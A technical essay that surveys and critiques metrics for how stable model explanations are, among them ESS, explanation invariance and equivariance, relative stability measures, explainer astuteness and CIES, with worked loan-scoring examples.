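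Refused loans have the same problem. One applicant may have too much debt and another no credit history, and a good explainer should give them different explanations. A high same-label score would be worrying if the lender knows that it refuses loans for several distinct reasons.

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* applies this rule to text with its Explanation Stability Score (ESS), which uses cosine similarity to compare the SHAP vectors of inputs with the same label.

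The experiments cover three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, trained to decide whether a text is positive or negative. The texts come from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and IMDB, a collection of whole reviews. The pairs use the true labels where these exist, so a positive review that the model misread as negative still counts as similar to the positive reviews it read correctly. The scores on the test sets were:

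| Model | SST-2, original | SST-2, paraphrased | IMDB, original | IMDB, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| RoBERTa | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.170 |
| DistilBERT | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

The paper concludes that RoBERTa's explanations were the most consistent and DistilBERT's the least. That conclusion depends on what each entry of a SHAP vector represents. The second entry is always debt in the loan data, but in a text it is whatever word or part of a word comes second, since these models split rare words into pieces called tokens.

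Suppose a model bases its decision entirely on the word "dull". Its attributions are (0, −0.9, 0) for "a dull film" and (0, 0, 0, −0.9) for "the film is dull". Padding the shorter vector with a zero gives a cosine similarity of 0, although "dull" receives all the attribution in both inputs. "Brilliant acting throughout" and "hilarious from start to finish" might both have an attribution of 0.9 for the first word and 0 for the rest. Their cosine similarity, again with padding, is 1, although the attribution falls on different words.

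The paper describes no step that matches words across sentences, so ESS depends partly on whether influential words tend to appear in the same positions. The low scores in the table are therefore poor evidence that the models reason inconsistently, and the gap between RoBERTa and DistilBERT can't show which of them reasons more consistently.

Giving each word its own entry would fix the example with "dull". But "a dull film" and "a tedious plot" would then have a cosine similarity of 0, even if the model applies the same rule to both, that disparaging adjectives make a review negative. Grouping words by meaning would help, although someone would have to decide which words mean the same thing.

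Sampling is also a problem because the experiments limited SHAP to 100 evaluations of the model per text. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model with one coefficient per token, so 100 evaluations are too few to determine the coefficients for a 300-token review. The paper acknowledges that ESS inherits noise from the explainer but does not measure how much.

### Paraphrases and negation

People often call two texts similar when they mean the same thing, so a paraphrase should be a good neighbour. In the ESS experiments, a paraphrase was a copy of the text in which each word had a 20% chance of being replaced with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word. "Plot" and "patch" are synonyms when they mean a piece of ground, so unless the software checks which sense is meant, "a clever plot" can become "a clever patch".

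Paraphrasing lowered BERT's score on SST-2 from 0.110 to 0.095, and a t-test gave *p* = 0.021. According to the paper's algorithm, the second score comes from comparing altered texts with other altered texts, so a sentence's explanation is never compared with that of its own paraphrase. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much paraphrasing changes an explanation, since every explanation could change completely while the average similarity among them stayed the same.

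The direct comparison would also have avoided much of the trouble with positions, because swapping one word for another usually leaves the other words in the same positions. The paper's claim that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrasing does not fit the table either. DistilBERT's SST-2 score fell by 23%, against 14% for BERT and 10% for RoBERTa. The drop looks small in absolute terms only because the score started near zero.

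Negation is especially hard for any rule that decides which texts are similar. A rule that counts changed words would rate "The film is good" as closer to "The film is not good", which adds one word and reverses the meaning, than to "The film is not bad", which changes more words but means nearly the same.

Even well-chosen neighbours can need different explanations. Suppose a model scores "the film is not bad" as 0 with both "not" and "bad" hidden, −0.8 with only "bad" revealed, −0.1 with only "not" revealed and 0.3 with both revealed. The SHAP value of "bad" is the average change in score from revealing it first (−0.8) and second (0.4), which is −0.2. The value of "not" is the average of −0.1 and 1.1, which is 0.5. In "the film is bad", the SHAP value of "bad" would be −0.8. The attribution to "bad" should change when "not" appears, because the model uses the word differently.

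In "the film is good", the word "good" might get an attribution score of 0.4. In the paraphrase "the film is not bad", the words "not bad" might get 0.5 and −0.2, which sum to 0.3. Whether these explanations agree depends on whether we compare single words or whole phrases. Comparing phrases seems more sensible here, but it requires a way to divide each sentence into matching parts.

The same numerical data can also be expressed in different ways. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, point out that supplying a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor an explanation calls important. They define similarity by choosing a family of small changes, such as noise, redundant features or gradual shifts in the data, and compute the mean distance Δ between the explanations before and after a change. Their Explanation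 Reliability Index is 1/(1 + Δ), so it equals 1 if the explanations stay the same. Each family has its own version of the index, which at least makes the choice of similarity explicit.

Their treatment of redundant features shows how much measured consistency can depend on how features are matched. To compare explanations with and without a duplicate feature, they delete the duplicate's attribution and keep the other. Suppose a lender's model uses yearly and monthly income equally, and SHAP splits an attribution of −0.02 into −0.01 for each. Deleting one leaves −0.01, so income's attribution appears to have halved, whereas adding the two would give −0.02. SHAP should split attribution evenly between interchangeable features, and the split counts as instability only because one of the two attributions is deleted.

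### Inputs related by a symmetry

Some kinds of data can be changed in certain ways without losing any information. Such a change is called a symmetry, and a model can be built to give exactly the same output before and after it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, use the example of an electrocardiogram, a recording of a heartbeat. Shifting the signal in time, and moving whatever runs off one end to the other, does not make a normal heartbeat abnormal. The shifted signal counts as similar even if it is far from the original in Euclidean distance, so no distance threshold is needed.

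Whether an explanation should change when the signal shifts depends on the type of explanation. A list of the most influential training examples should stay the same (invariance), while a feature attribution should shift with the signal (equivariance). If the model relied on a spike at the second time step and the spike moves to the fourth, the attribution should move to the fourth too.

Suppose a signal has five time steps and its attribution is (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). If the signal shifts by two steps, a perfect explainer returns (0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.1). The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0, and the explanation variance over all five possible shifts is 0.62. If we undo each shift before comparing, the cosine similarity is 1 and the variance is 0. As with the words in ESS, we need to match the entries before the comparison is meaningful.

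Crabbé and van der Schaar turn this into two scores. For a set *G* of symmetries and a similarity *s*, which is the cosine for numerical explanations,

Invariance = (1/|*G*|) Σ *s*(φ(*gx*), φ(*x*)),

Equivariance = (1/|*G*|) Σ *s*(φ(*gx*), *g*φ(*x*)),

where *gx* is the input after symmetry *g* and *g*φ(*x*) is the original attribution after the same change. A score of 1 is perfect. Some sets of symmetries are enormous, since there are more than 10³² ways to renumber the atoms of a large molecule or the points of a three-dimensional object. For these they averaged over 50 random symmetries per input.

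One study tested explainers on heartbeats, molecules, three-dimensional objects, images and film reviews. Gradient Shap, which combines gradients with ideas from SHAP, often produced attributions that did not transform with the input. In five examples with images of clothing, shifting the image left the predictions essentially unchanged, but the attribution maps before and after had cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.21, even after correcting for the shift. This happens because Gradient Shap compares the input with random baseline signals that do not shift with it. An all-zero baseline is the same after any shift, and with such a baseline several attribution methods are provably equivariant for the symmetries tested, meaning that their attributions transform with the input.

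Methods that use the model's loss (its measure of error) to find influential training examples were invariant throughout. Methods that compare internal representations were reliably invariant only when they used an invariant layer.

If an explainer is not invariant, averaging its explanations over all the symmetries makes its invariance score exactly 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer explainers that are invariant by design and warn that the average describes a whole class of equivalent inputs rather than the original one. Because averaging guarantees a perfect score, that score gives no evidence about the model.

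Approximate symmetry is much less reassuring than exact symmetry. In image models that were only approximately unaffected by rotations and reflections, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the gradients lost their equivariance. This resembles the bull mastiff example, in which the predicted probability hardly changed but the gradient map changed completely.

These scores also measure something different from sensitivity to noise. On 1,000 heartbeats, the correlation between equivariance and max-sensitivity ranged from −0.62 for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input, to −0.23 for feature ablation. Explanations that were more sensitive to noise tended to be less equivariant, but neither score could replace the other.

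The main limitation is that few kinds of data have useful symmetries. Crabbé and van der Schaar exclude tabular data, since no shift or rotation turns one loan applicant into an equivalent one. Their film-review model is also a doubtful case. It uses a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and ignores the order, so reordering a review never changes the model's output. But reordering can change what the review means, for example by turning "good, not bad" into "bad, not good", whereas renumbering the atoms of a molecule leaves the molecule unchanged.

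### Closeness in the model's output

If a model treats two similar-looking inputs differently, it may seem unfair to demand similar explanations. Kiourti and colleagues therefore count *x*′ as similar to *x* if it is within a distance ρ of *x* and its logit for the predicted class (the raw score before conversion to a probability) differs from that of *x* by at most δ. Their score is the average distance between the explanation of *x* and the explanations of these similar inputs, so it is a version of average sensitivity with a different set of neighbours.

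To find these neighbours, they trained a generative adversarial network for each image. One part of the network generates images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which here were about 1,500 copies of the original image. They set no explicit ρ and relied on the copies to keep the generated images close to the original. They note that images that looked similar were not always numerically close.

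The penalty in Kiourti and colleagues' printed formula also seems to work against the definition. It shrinks as a generated image's logit falls towards δ below the original's and is zero below that point, so it pushes the logit away from the original's. They report that the logits nevertheless stayed within δ of the original's.

Kiourti and colleagues compared explainers on well-trained and badly trained models, for example two image classifiers with accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. Under a sensitivity score that took neighbours from the training set, Integrated Gradients was the least robust explainer for the better model and the fourth most robust for the worse one. Under the new score, the order of the explainers was the same for both models. They regard this as an advantage because they want to evaluate the explainer independently of the model. The result is suggestive, but a score that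 always produced the same arbitrary order would also pass this test. An explainer may also work better on some models than on others.

Similar outputs can still have different causes. The model from the first section relies on debt for applicants with incomes below $41,100 and on credit history for those above. It may give almost the same output for two applicants just either side of that threshold. This rule counts them as similar because their inputs and outputs are both close, so an accurate explainer gets a bad consistency score for reporting that the model switched from debt to credit history.

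### Closeness inside the model

The activations in a model's hidden layers might reveal such a switch. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) uses them in a test called Dataset Consistency. For many pairs of texts, the test measures how much the activations differ and how much the attributions differ, then computes Spearman's ρ between the two. It needs no cutoff between similar and dissimilar inputs. An explainer scores well only if its explanations differ more where the activations differ more, so one that gave every text the same attribution would not score well.

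Agarwal and colleagues build activations into a ratio like the Lipschitz estimate. They objected that the Lipschitz estimate leaves out what happens inside the model and relies on the model behaving the same way on nearby inputs. They trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points arranged in circles, then added noise to a point from one class. The network predicted the same class for all the noisy copies, but some had hidden activations far from the original's and close to those of the other class. They argue that explanations *should* vary where the model's behaviour does.

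Their first measure, relative input stability (RIS), divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input:

RIS = max ‖(φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)) / φ(*x*)‖ / max(‖(*x* − *x*′) / *x*‖, ε).

The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator above zero. The maximum covers neighbours with the same predicted class. Relative representation stability (RRS) keeps the numerator but uses the hidden activations *h*:

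RRS = max ‖(φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)) / φ(*x*)‖ / max(‖(*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)) / *h*(*x*)‖, ε).

Relative output stability (ROS) uses the logits *ℓ* and takes their absolute difference, so it does not require access to the inside of the model:

ROS = max ‖(φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)) / φ(*x*)‖ / max(‖*ℓ*(*x*) − *ℓ*(*x*′)‖, ε).

All three measures are higher for less stable explanations, despite their names. Between applicants A and B, income changes by 0.25% and missed payments do not change, so the relative change in the input is 0.0025. If the relative change in the explanation is 0.5, the ratio for RIS is 200, and the explanation appears very unstable. If the relative change in the hidden activations is 0.4, the ratio for RRS is only 1.25, because the model's internal representations of A and B also differ. If the activations change by only 0.0025, the ratio for RRS is also 200, and the explainer is harder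 to defend.

Relative changes are used because they make explainers with different scales comparable, but they cause problems near zero. An attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 changes by 200%, while one that goes from 0.4 to 0.3 changes by 25%. If an applicant has no missed payments, that feature equals 0 and the formula divides by zero, since ε protects only the norm as a whole. Relative changes also depend on the unit of measurement. Going from 10 °C to 11 °C is a 10% change, but the same step in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 51.8, is a 3.6% change.

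Agarwal and colleagues also derive bounds that connect the measures. If the hidden layer has Lipschitz constant *L*₁, its activations cannot change by more than *L*₁ times the change in the input, and they conclude that RIS < *L*₁(‖*h*(*x*)‖/‖*x*‖) × RRS. A similar bound limits RRS in terms of ROS. So if a model's layers have small Lipschitz constants, an explainer that is stable with respect to the activations should also be stable with respect to the input. The derivation takes ‖*x*‖ and ‖*h*(*x*)‖ outside the norms, which would be exact if the definitions divided each vector by its overall length, but they divide each entry by its own value. The bound on RIS still held in their experiments, where it averaged 233% higher than the measured values.

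The experiments used three tabular data sets: German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 defendants) and Adult (48,842 people, with the task of predicting income). For each data set, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer were trained, and explanations were generated for 100 test inputs and 50 noisy copies of each input. The experiments compared six explainers and a control that assigned importance at random.

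No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on RRS and ROS, beating the others by 12.7% on average. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as Agarwal and colleagues give for the noise that created the neighbours. SmoothGrad therefore averaged over largely overlapping regions for each input and its neighbours, which would steady its explanations for any model. Median RIS was lower than median RRS and ROS for every explainer, but the three measures have different denominators, so this does not mean that explanations are steadier with respect to inputs than to activations.

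For the neural networks, *h* was the hidden layer before its ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. If a unit's value is −3 for one input and −1 for another, the inputs count as different, even though the rest of the network receives zero for both. Using a later layer would avoid this, but the distances would then depend on the choice of layer.

### When the model decides what is similar

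Using the model's own activations or outputs to judge similarity is circular. Suppose the lender's model has wrongly learned to ignore whether a missed payment was the applicant's fault or a bank error. Two applicants who differ only in this respect have identical activations, so they count as the same case. Their explanations match, and every consistency score is perfect because of the error that an auditor most needs to find.

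"Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have opposite meanings but contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model gives them the same activations and the same output. An explainer that assigns each word the same attribution in both phrases is describing the model accurately. But if someone uses the model to decide which texts are paraphrases, these two will count as paraphrases, and the consistent explanations will seem to confirm it.

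The opposite error is also possible. If a model responds differently to the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, its activations for the two will be far apart. This makes the denominator of RRS large, so RRS can be low even when the explanations for what is really the same input are very different.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the test checks whether an explainer follows the model, it is reasonable to count inputs as similar when their activations in the model are close, because the explainer should reproduce the model's mistakes. If the test checks whether the model treats like cases alike, the standard has to come from outside the model. A lender, for instance, could have loan officers decide which differences between applicants should matter before anyone computes a score. The lender could also use both standards and examine the pairs of applicants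 on which they disagree. If the officers consider two applicants equivalent but their activations are far apart, or the reverse, the model may be drawing the wrong distinctions, even if its explanations are consistent.

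## Can low variance come from a smooth model rather than stable reasoning?

Suppose the loan officers have agreed which applicants are alike, and the explanations of the model's decisions for those applicants hardly differ. The model may be applying one rule to all of them, or it may just be smooth, so that its output and attributions can't change much between such similar applicants. For gradient explanations, we can calculate exactly how the variance depends on the model's shape.

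### Gradient variance and curvature

Let each neighbour be *Z* = *x* + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance *s*² in every feature and no correlation between features. If the noise is small, the gradient at *Z* is approximately

∇*f*(*Z*) ≈ ∇*f*(*x*) + *H*ε.

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the gradient for feature *i* changes as feature *j* changes. In a loan model, one entry might record how much more heavily debt counts as income falls. The noise averages to zero, so the average explanation μ is approximately ∇*f*(*x*), and each neighbour's explanation differs from it by *H*ε. Explanation variance is therefore

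V ≈ E‖*H*ε‖² = *s*²‖*H*‖²,

where ‖*H*‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Products of the noise in two different features average to zero, so they drop out.

Only second derivatives appear in the result. The function 100*a* + 100*b* is very steep, but its second derivatives are all zero, so V is zero. The function *ab* is much flatter near the origin, but its gradient, (*b*, *a*), changes with the input, so V is 2*s*². For a gradient explainer, then, variance measures how curved the model is around the applicant, not which features the model uses.

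The argument extends to any explainer whose attributions are differentiable. Let *J* be the explainer's Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each attribution changes with each feature. Then V ≈ *s*²‖*J*‖². When the attributions are the model's gradient, *J* is the Hessian. For most other explainers, *J* also contains the gradient itself. For example, some explainers multiply each feature's gradient by its value, so the attribution changes with the feature even if the gradient is constant.

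Switching to the local Lipschitz estimate or max-sensitivity does not avoid this, because both depend on the same matrix *J* as the variance. For small changes, the local Lipschitz estimate is close to the largest singular value of *J*, which is the greatest factor by which *J* stretches any vector. Max-sensitivity within a small radius *r* is about *r* times that value.

### Three simple models

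Suppose a lender's model uses only the applicant's postcode. Let *p* be the share of past borrowers in that postcode who defaulted, and let the score be 0.9 − 0.3*p*. For every applicant, the gradient is −0.3 for *p* and zero for every other feature, so gradient variance is zero for any set of neighbours. Here the low variance correctly indicates that the model applies one rule. But that rule scores people by where they live, and any other linear rule would also have zero variance.

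A second model scores 2*a* + *b*. Its gradient is (2, 1) for every neighbour, so the gradient's variance is zero. SHAP, with hidden features set to a fixed baseline, attributes to *a* twice its difference from its baseline, and to *b* its difference from its own baseline. The Jacobian of these attributions has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.1² × (2² + 1²) = 0.05. The model follows the same rule throughout, and the SHAP values vary only because the inputs do. A larger debt should count more against an applicant, so an accurate explanation should produce some variance in SHAP values.

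The third model is *x* + 0.001 sin(1000*x*). Its output never differs from the straight line *x* by more than 0.001, so its plot would look straight. But its gradient is 1 + cos(1000*x*), which goes from 2 to 0 and back each time *x* increases by about 0.006. With noise of 0.1, the neighbours' gradients cover that whole range, with a variance of about 0.5.

| Model | Gradient variance | SHAP variance |
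|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.3*p* | 0 | 0.0009 |
| 2*a* + *b* | 0 | 0.05 |
| *x* + 0.001 sin(1000*x*) | 0.5 | 0.01 |

*All values are for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.*

The third model has the highest gradient variance, but its SHAP variance is lower than the second model's. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus a constant, so it varies as much as the output. The approximation fails for this model. Its second derivative reaches 1,000, so the formula would give a variance of up to 10,000 at some points and zero at others. The approximation only holds when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the curvature changes, which here means well below 0.001.

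A model can be smooth in its outputs, meaning its score changes little when the input does, or in its gradients, meaning its slope changes little. If the output never changes by more than *L* times the change in the input, no gradient is longer than *L*, so the gradient variance V cannot exceed *L*². Within that limit, the gradients can still point in completely different directions. In the 2018 experiments, for example, the bull mastiff picture had a steady output but an unsteady gradient.

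ReLU networks need a separate argument because their second derivatives are zero inside each linear piece. The formula therefore gives zero for very small noise, however sharply the gradient jumps at the nearest border. If the noise is large enough to push a fraction *q* of the neighbours over one border, the variance is *q*(1 − *q*) times the squared size of the jump. For a jump from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9), the variance peaks at 0.125, when half the neighbours cross.

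### A gradual change of rule

The model in the postcode example was smooth and used a single rule, but a smooth model can also change its rule. Suppose a lender's model weighs debt and credit history, each measured from 0 to 1, and the weight on debt falls evenly from 1 to 0 as income rises from 20,000 to 80,000 dollars. Credit history gets the remaining weight. For the two applicants who earn 41,000 and 41,200 dollars, the weights on debt are 0.650 and 0.647, so their refusal letters would match. For applicants who earn 25,000 and 75,000 dollars, the weights on debt are 0.92 and 0.08.

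The model with a threshold at $41,100 also uses debt to assess poorer applicants and credit history to assess richer ones. If we vary only income, with a standard deviation of $200 around $41,100, the variance of the gradients for debt and credit history is 0.5 for the threshold model and about 0.00002 for the gradual one. The score shows how abruptly the grounds for refusal change, but gives very little information about whether they change across the whole range of applicants.

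The gradual model's reasoning is almost identical for any two close neighbours, and local consistency means no more than that. It does not show that the model applies one rule to everyone. A lender that compares each applicant only with others whose incomes are within 200 dollars would find no inconsistency, even though it refuses its poorest and richest applicants for different reasons.

### Explainer astuteness

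SHAP never calculates a gradient, so the curvature argument does not apply to it directly. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved that smooth outputs make SHAP values steady too. They measure steadiness by explainer astuteness. If *x* and *x*′ are random draws from the data, astuteness is

A = P[‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖ ≤ λ‖*x* − *x*′‖, given that ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *r*].

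Astuteness is the share of nearby pairs whose explanations differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. A local Lipschitz estimate, by contrast, depends only on the worst pair. The term "astuteness" comes from work on classifiers, where it means the probability that nearby inputs receive the same label.

Khan and colleagues define the smoothness of the model in the same way. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant *L* if |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖ for at least a share 1 − α of the nearby pairs. The proof for SHAP then has five steps:

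1. The SHAP value of feature *i* is a weighted average of the changes in output from revealing *i*, and the weights add up to 1.
2. To compare *x* with *x*′, subtract one SHAP value from the other and pair each partly hidden version of *x* with the version of *x*′ that hides the same features.
3. Each term now contains two changes in output, one with *i* revealed and one with *i* hidden. Replacing every change with the largest one shows that the SHAP value of *i* differs by at most twice that largest change.
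4. Hiding a feature sets it to zero in both inputs, which cannot move them further apart. If the model is Lipschitz on these versions as well, the SHAP value of *i* differs by at most 2*L*‖*x* − *x*′‖.
5. With *d* features, the whole vector can differ by at most *d*^(1/*p*) times the largest difference in a single feature, where *p* is the exponent of the distance (2 for Euclidean distance).

SHAP is astute with λ = 2·*d*^(1/*p*)·*L*. With Euclidean distance, λ is about 3.5*L* for three features and 56*L* for a 784-pixel MNIST digit. The true limit may be much lower. For the model 2*a* + *b*, *L* is about 2.24 and the bound is 6.3, but the SHAP values never change by more than twice the change in the input.

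Step 4 is the weakest in the probabilistic version, because smoothness on real applicants does not guarantee smoothness on applicants with some features set to zero. Khan and colleagues allow for this by replacing α with a larger failure probability β, which they argue approaches α if exact zeros are rare in the data. But the proof in their appendix counts only the partly hidden applications whose *complete* originals violate the smoothness condition. It would therefore leave out erratic behavior on partly hidden applications if the model behaved well on the complete ones. The problem disappears if the model is Lipschitz everywhere, including on partly hidden applications.

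They proved the same bound for explainers that remove one feature at a time, such as CXPlain. For RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks that leave a feature visible, they proved a bound half as large, but only for models that are Lipschitz without exceptions.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Under these conditions, smoothness is enough to produce steady explanations. The proof depends only on how fast the model's output changes, so it would apply equally to a sensible loan model, the postcode model, and a model whose reasons change gradually. We therefore can't use steady SHAP values to tell these models apart.

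A model doesn't generally have to be smooth for its explanations to be steady. The function 100*a* + 100*b* has a constant gradient even though its Lipschitz constant is large. SHAP values, however, add up to the difference between the output and the output with every feature hidden, so they can stay steady only if the output does. With *d* features and Euclidean distance, the output can change by at most √*d* times the change in the SHAP vector. If the SHAP vector of an applicant with three features changes by 0.01, the score can change by at most about 0.017. The output still doesn't have to be as smooth as the theorem assumes.

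A smooth model also doesn't guarantee low variance with every explainer. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME often sorts numerical features into bins before it explains tabular data. Applicants whose features all fall into the same bins get the same explanation, but two on either side of a bin boundary may get completely different ones, even if they are very similar and the model is smooth.

Their comparison of LIME and SHAP on existing models also suggests that steadiness doesn't depend only on the model's form. On HELOC, a data set about home-equity credit, they measured the area under the astuteness curve as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.1. LIME was much steadier on a neural network (0.506) than on a logistic regression (0.045), whose output is linear before its conversion to a probability. SHAP was slightly steadier on the logistic regression (0.177, against 0.130 on the neural network). Scale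 may explain some of this, since λ is an absolute limit and larger attributions exceed it sooner.

### Experiments with smoothed networks

To test the theory, Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network three times on each data set, with a strong limit on its Lipschitz constant, a weak limit, and no limit. They enforced the limit layer by layer, moving a layer's weights back within it whenever an update pushed them past it. For SHAP, RISE and CXPlain, astuteness reached 1 at smaller values of λ when the limit was strong.

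The strongest limit was expensive. On the image data sets for which they report accuracy, the results were:

| Test accuracy | No limit | Weak limit | Strong limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 49.7% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| MNIST | 97.6% | 96.9% | 80.9% |

The network with the steadiest explanations was by far the least accurate. The weak limit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on either data set, which suggests that a model can be smoothed somewhat without losing much accuracy.

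The experiment supports the theorem, but part of the gain may again come from scale. Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant tends to shrink its output and therefore its SHAP values, so more pairs fall under any fixed λ. Comparing normalised attributions would show how much of the gain remains.

A second experiment compared the measured astuteness with the lower bound the theorems predict, for four kinds of classifier. The measured value was always higher, often by a wide margin. For SHAP on a two-layer network trained on MNIST, the area under the curve was 0.994, against a predicted minimum of 0.553. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound could be tighter. They also set *r* to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as nearby, which for a lender would mean comparing applicants who have little in common.

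The synthetic data set Orange-skin has ten features, and the class depends on the squares of the first four. A linear model cannot represent this pattern, because a value of 2 in one of those four features has the same effect on the class as a value of −2. Yet SHAP's explanations were steadiest for the linear model, with an astuteness of 0.994, compared with 0.954 and 0.969 for the two neural networks and 0.945 for a support vector machine.

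### The Credibility Index via Explanation Stability

A newer measure addresses smoothness explicitly. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, designed the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) for business users, who mostly look at the top few reasons for a prediction. They rank the features by the size of their attributions in the original explanation and give the feature with rank *r*ⱼ a weight *w*ⱼ proportional to 1/*r*ⱼ, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The score is

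CIES(*x*) = max(0, 1 − D/N), where

D = the average over neighbours *x*′ of Σ *w*ⱼ|φⱼ(*x*) − φⱼ(*x*′)|, and N = Σ *w*ⱼ|φⱼ(*x*)|.

D is the weighted change in the explanation and N is its weighted size. The score is 1 if no attribution changed and 0 if the average change was at least as large as the explanation.

For the first loan applicant, the attributions were −0.20 for debt, −0.05 for credit history and −0.02 for income. The weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so N is about 0.126. If the only neighbour is the second applicant, whose attributions for debt and credit history are swapped, D is about 0.123 and CIES is 0.03. But if there are 20 neighbours and the other 19 have the same explanation as the original, CIES is 0.95, so the score can look excellent even when one neighbour in twenty gets a different main reason.

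Văduva and colleagues used three data sets: 7,043 telephone customers who might cancel, 1,000 German loan applicants, and 1,470 employees who might resign. They trained four models made of decision trees on each data set: a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. A random forest averages many separately trained trees, while the other three use boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. They trained every model once on the original data and once on data rebalanced with SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rarer class.

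For each of these 24 combinations, they scored 100 test inputs with 20 neighbours each. They made the neighbours by adding Gaussian noise to the numerical features, with a standard deviation of 3% of each feature's value, to imitate rounding and reporting delays. However, their algorithm scales the features before adding the noise. If the scaling subtracts the mean, as it commonly does, an income near the mean becomes close to zero and gets almost no noise, while a very high or very low income gets more.

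Averaged over all the data, the random forest scored 0.927, CatBoost 0.924, LightGBM 0.863 and XGBoost 0.848. The order stayed the same under four other ways of weighting the features, including equal weights.

### How much of CIES is smoothness?

Văduva and colleagues checked whether CIES only measures how steady the predictions are. They defined prediction stability as one minus the average absolute change in predicted probability across the neighbours. They computed its rank correlation with CIES over the test inputs, and squared the correlation to estimate how much variation the two scores share.

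| Model | Rank correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.72 | about 52% |
| XGBoost | 0.44 | about 20% |
| CatBoost | 0.38 | about 15% |
| LightGBM | 0.33 | about 11% |

They conclude that smoothness is a substantial confound for random forests, but for boosted trees 80–89% of the variation in CIES is independent of prediction stability. They also find many inputs whose explanations change while their predictions barely do, which a check on predictions alone would miss.

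This is good evidence that CIES measures more than steady predictions, but weaker evidence that the remaining 80–89% is unrelated to the shape of the model. The SHAP values were exact, so the explainer added no random noise, and every change in an attribution came from how the model responds to the complete or partly hidden input. The 80–89% therefore still reflects the model. Part of it may be the equivalent of curvature, as in *x* + 0.001 sin(1000*x*), where the output changes little between nearby inputs but the slope changes a lot. Trees have no useful slope because their output is a series of steps, but the steps can cancel out in the prediction and still change the attributions.

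The calculation would also lower the correlation in two ways. CIES divides by the size of the explanation but prediction stability does not, so two employees whose probabilities move by the same amount can have very different CIES scores. Using only 20 neighbours also makes both scores rough estimates, which weakens any correlation between them. The 80–89% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the part of CIES that smooth outputs do not explain.

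### Steady explanations of a weak model

The clearest warning comes from the employee data. The random forest trained on the original data had a CIES of 0.936, but its accuracy of 83.7% was slightly lower than that of a guess that ignores every feature. Only 16.1% of the employees in the data resigned, so always guessing "stays" would be right about 83.9% of the time.

The forest's F1 score was 0.172. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who left with the share of leavers the model found. The reported figures fit a test set of 294 employees, 47 of whom left. The forest would then have flagged 11 people, 5 of them correctly, and missed the other 42 leavers. Rebalancing made the model more useful. Accuracy was 85.0% and F1 rose to 0.333, which fits 11 leavers found out of 47. However, the explanations became less steady, with CIES falling to 0.772.

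This shows that a model can score above 0.9 on CIES without predicting well. The forest may still have learned something, since five correct out of 11 is much better than the 16% expected from picking employees at random. F1 also depends on the cutoff for calling someone a leaver, so the forest's probabilities may rank employees better than its F1 suggests. Small attributions alone can't explain the high CIES either, because CIES measures change relative to the size of the explanation, and shrinking every attribution tenfold would leave the score unchanged.

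Văduva and colleagues found no systematic relationship between CIES and F1, so weak models are not generally steadier. LightGBM, trained on the same original data, had the same CIES of 0.936 with an F1 of 0.375 and an accuracy of 86.4%. Rebalancing lowered CIES for all four models on the employee data, most of all for LightGBM, which fell to 0.700. On the German loan data, though, XGBoost improved slightly on both scores, from 0.894 to 0.910 in CIES and from 0.604 to 0.615 in F1. A lender would therefore need to check the two scores separately.

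### Why CIES and the Lipschitz estimate disagree

Văduva and colleagues also compared CIES with the local Lipschitz estimate, which they converted to a score between 0 and 1 by taking 1/(1 + the ratio).

| Model | CIES | CIES with equal weights | Lipschitz score, largest ratio | Lipschitz score, mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.921 |
| CatBoost | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.307 | 0.494 |
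| LightGBM | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.144 | 0.280 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.766 | 0.159 | 0.291 |

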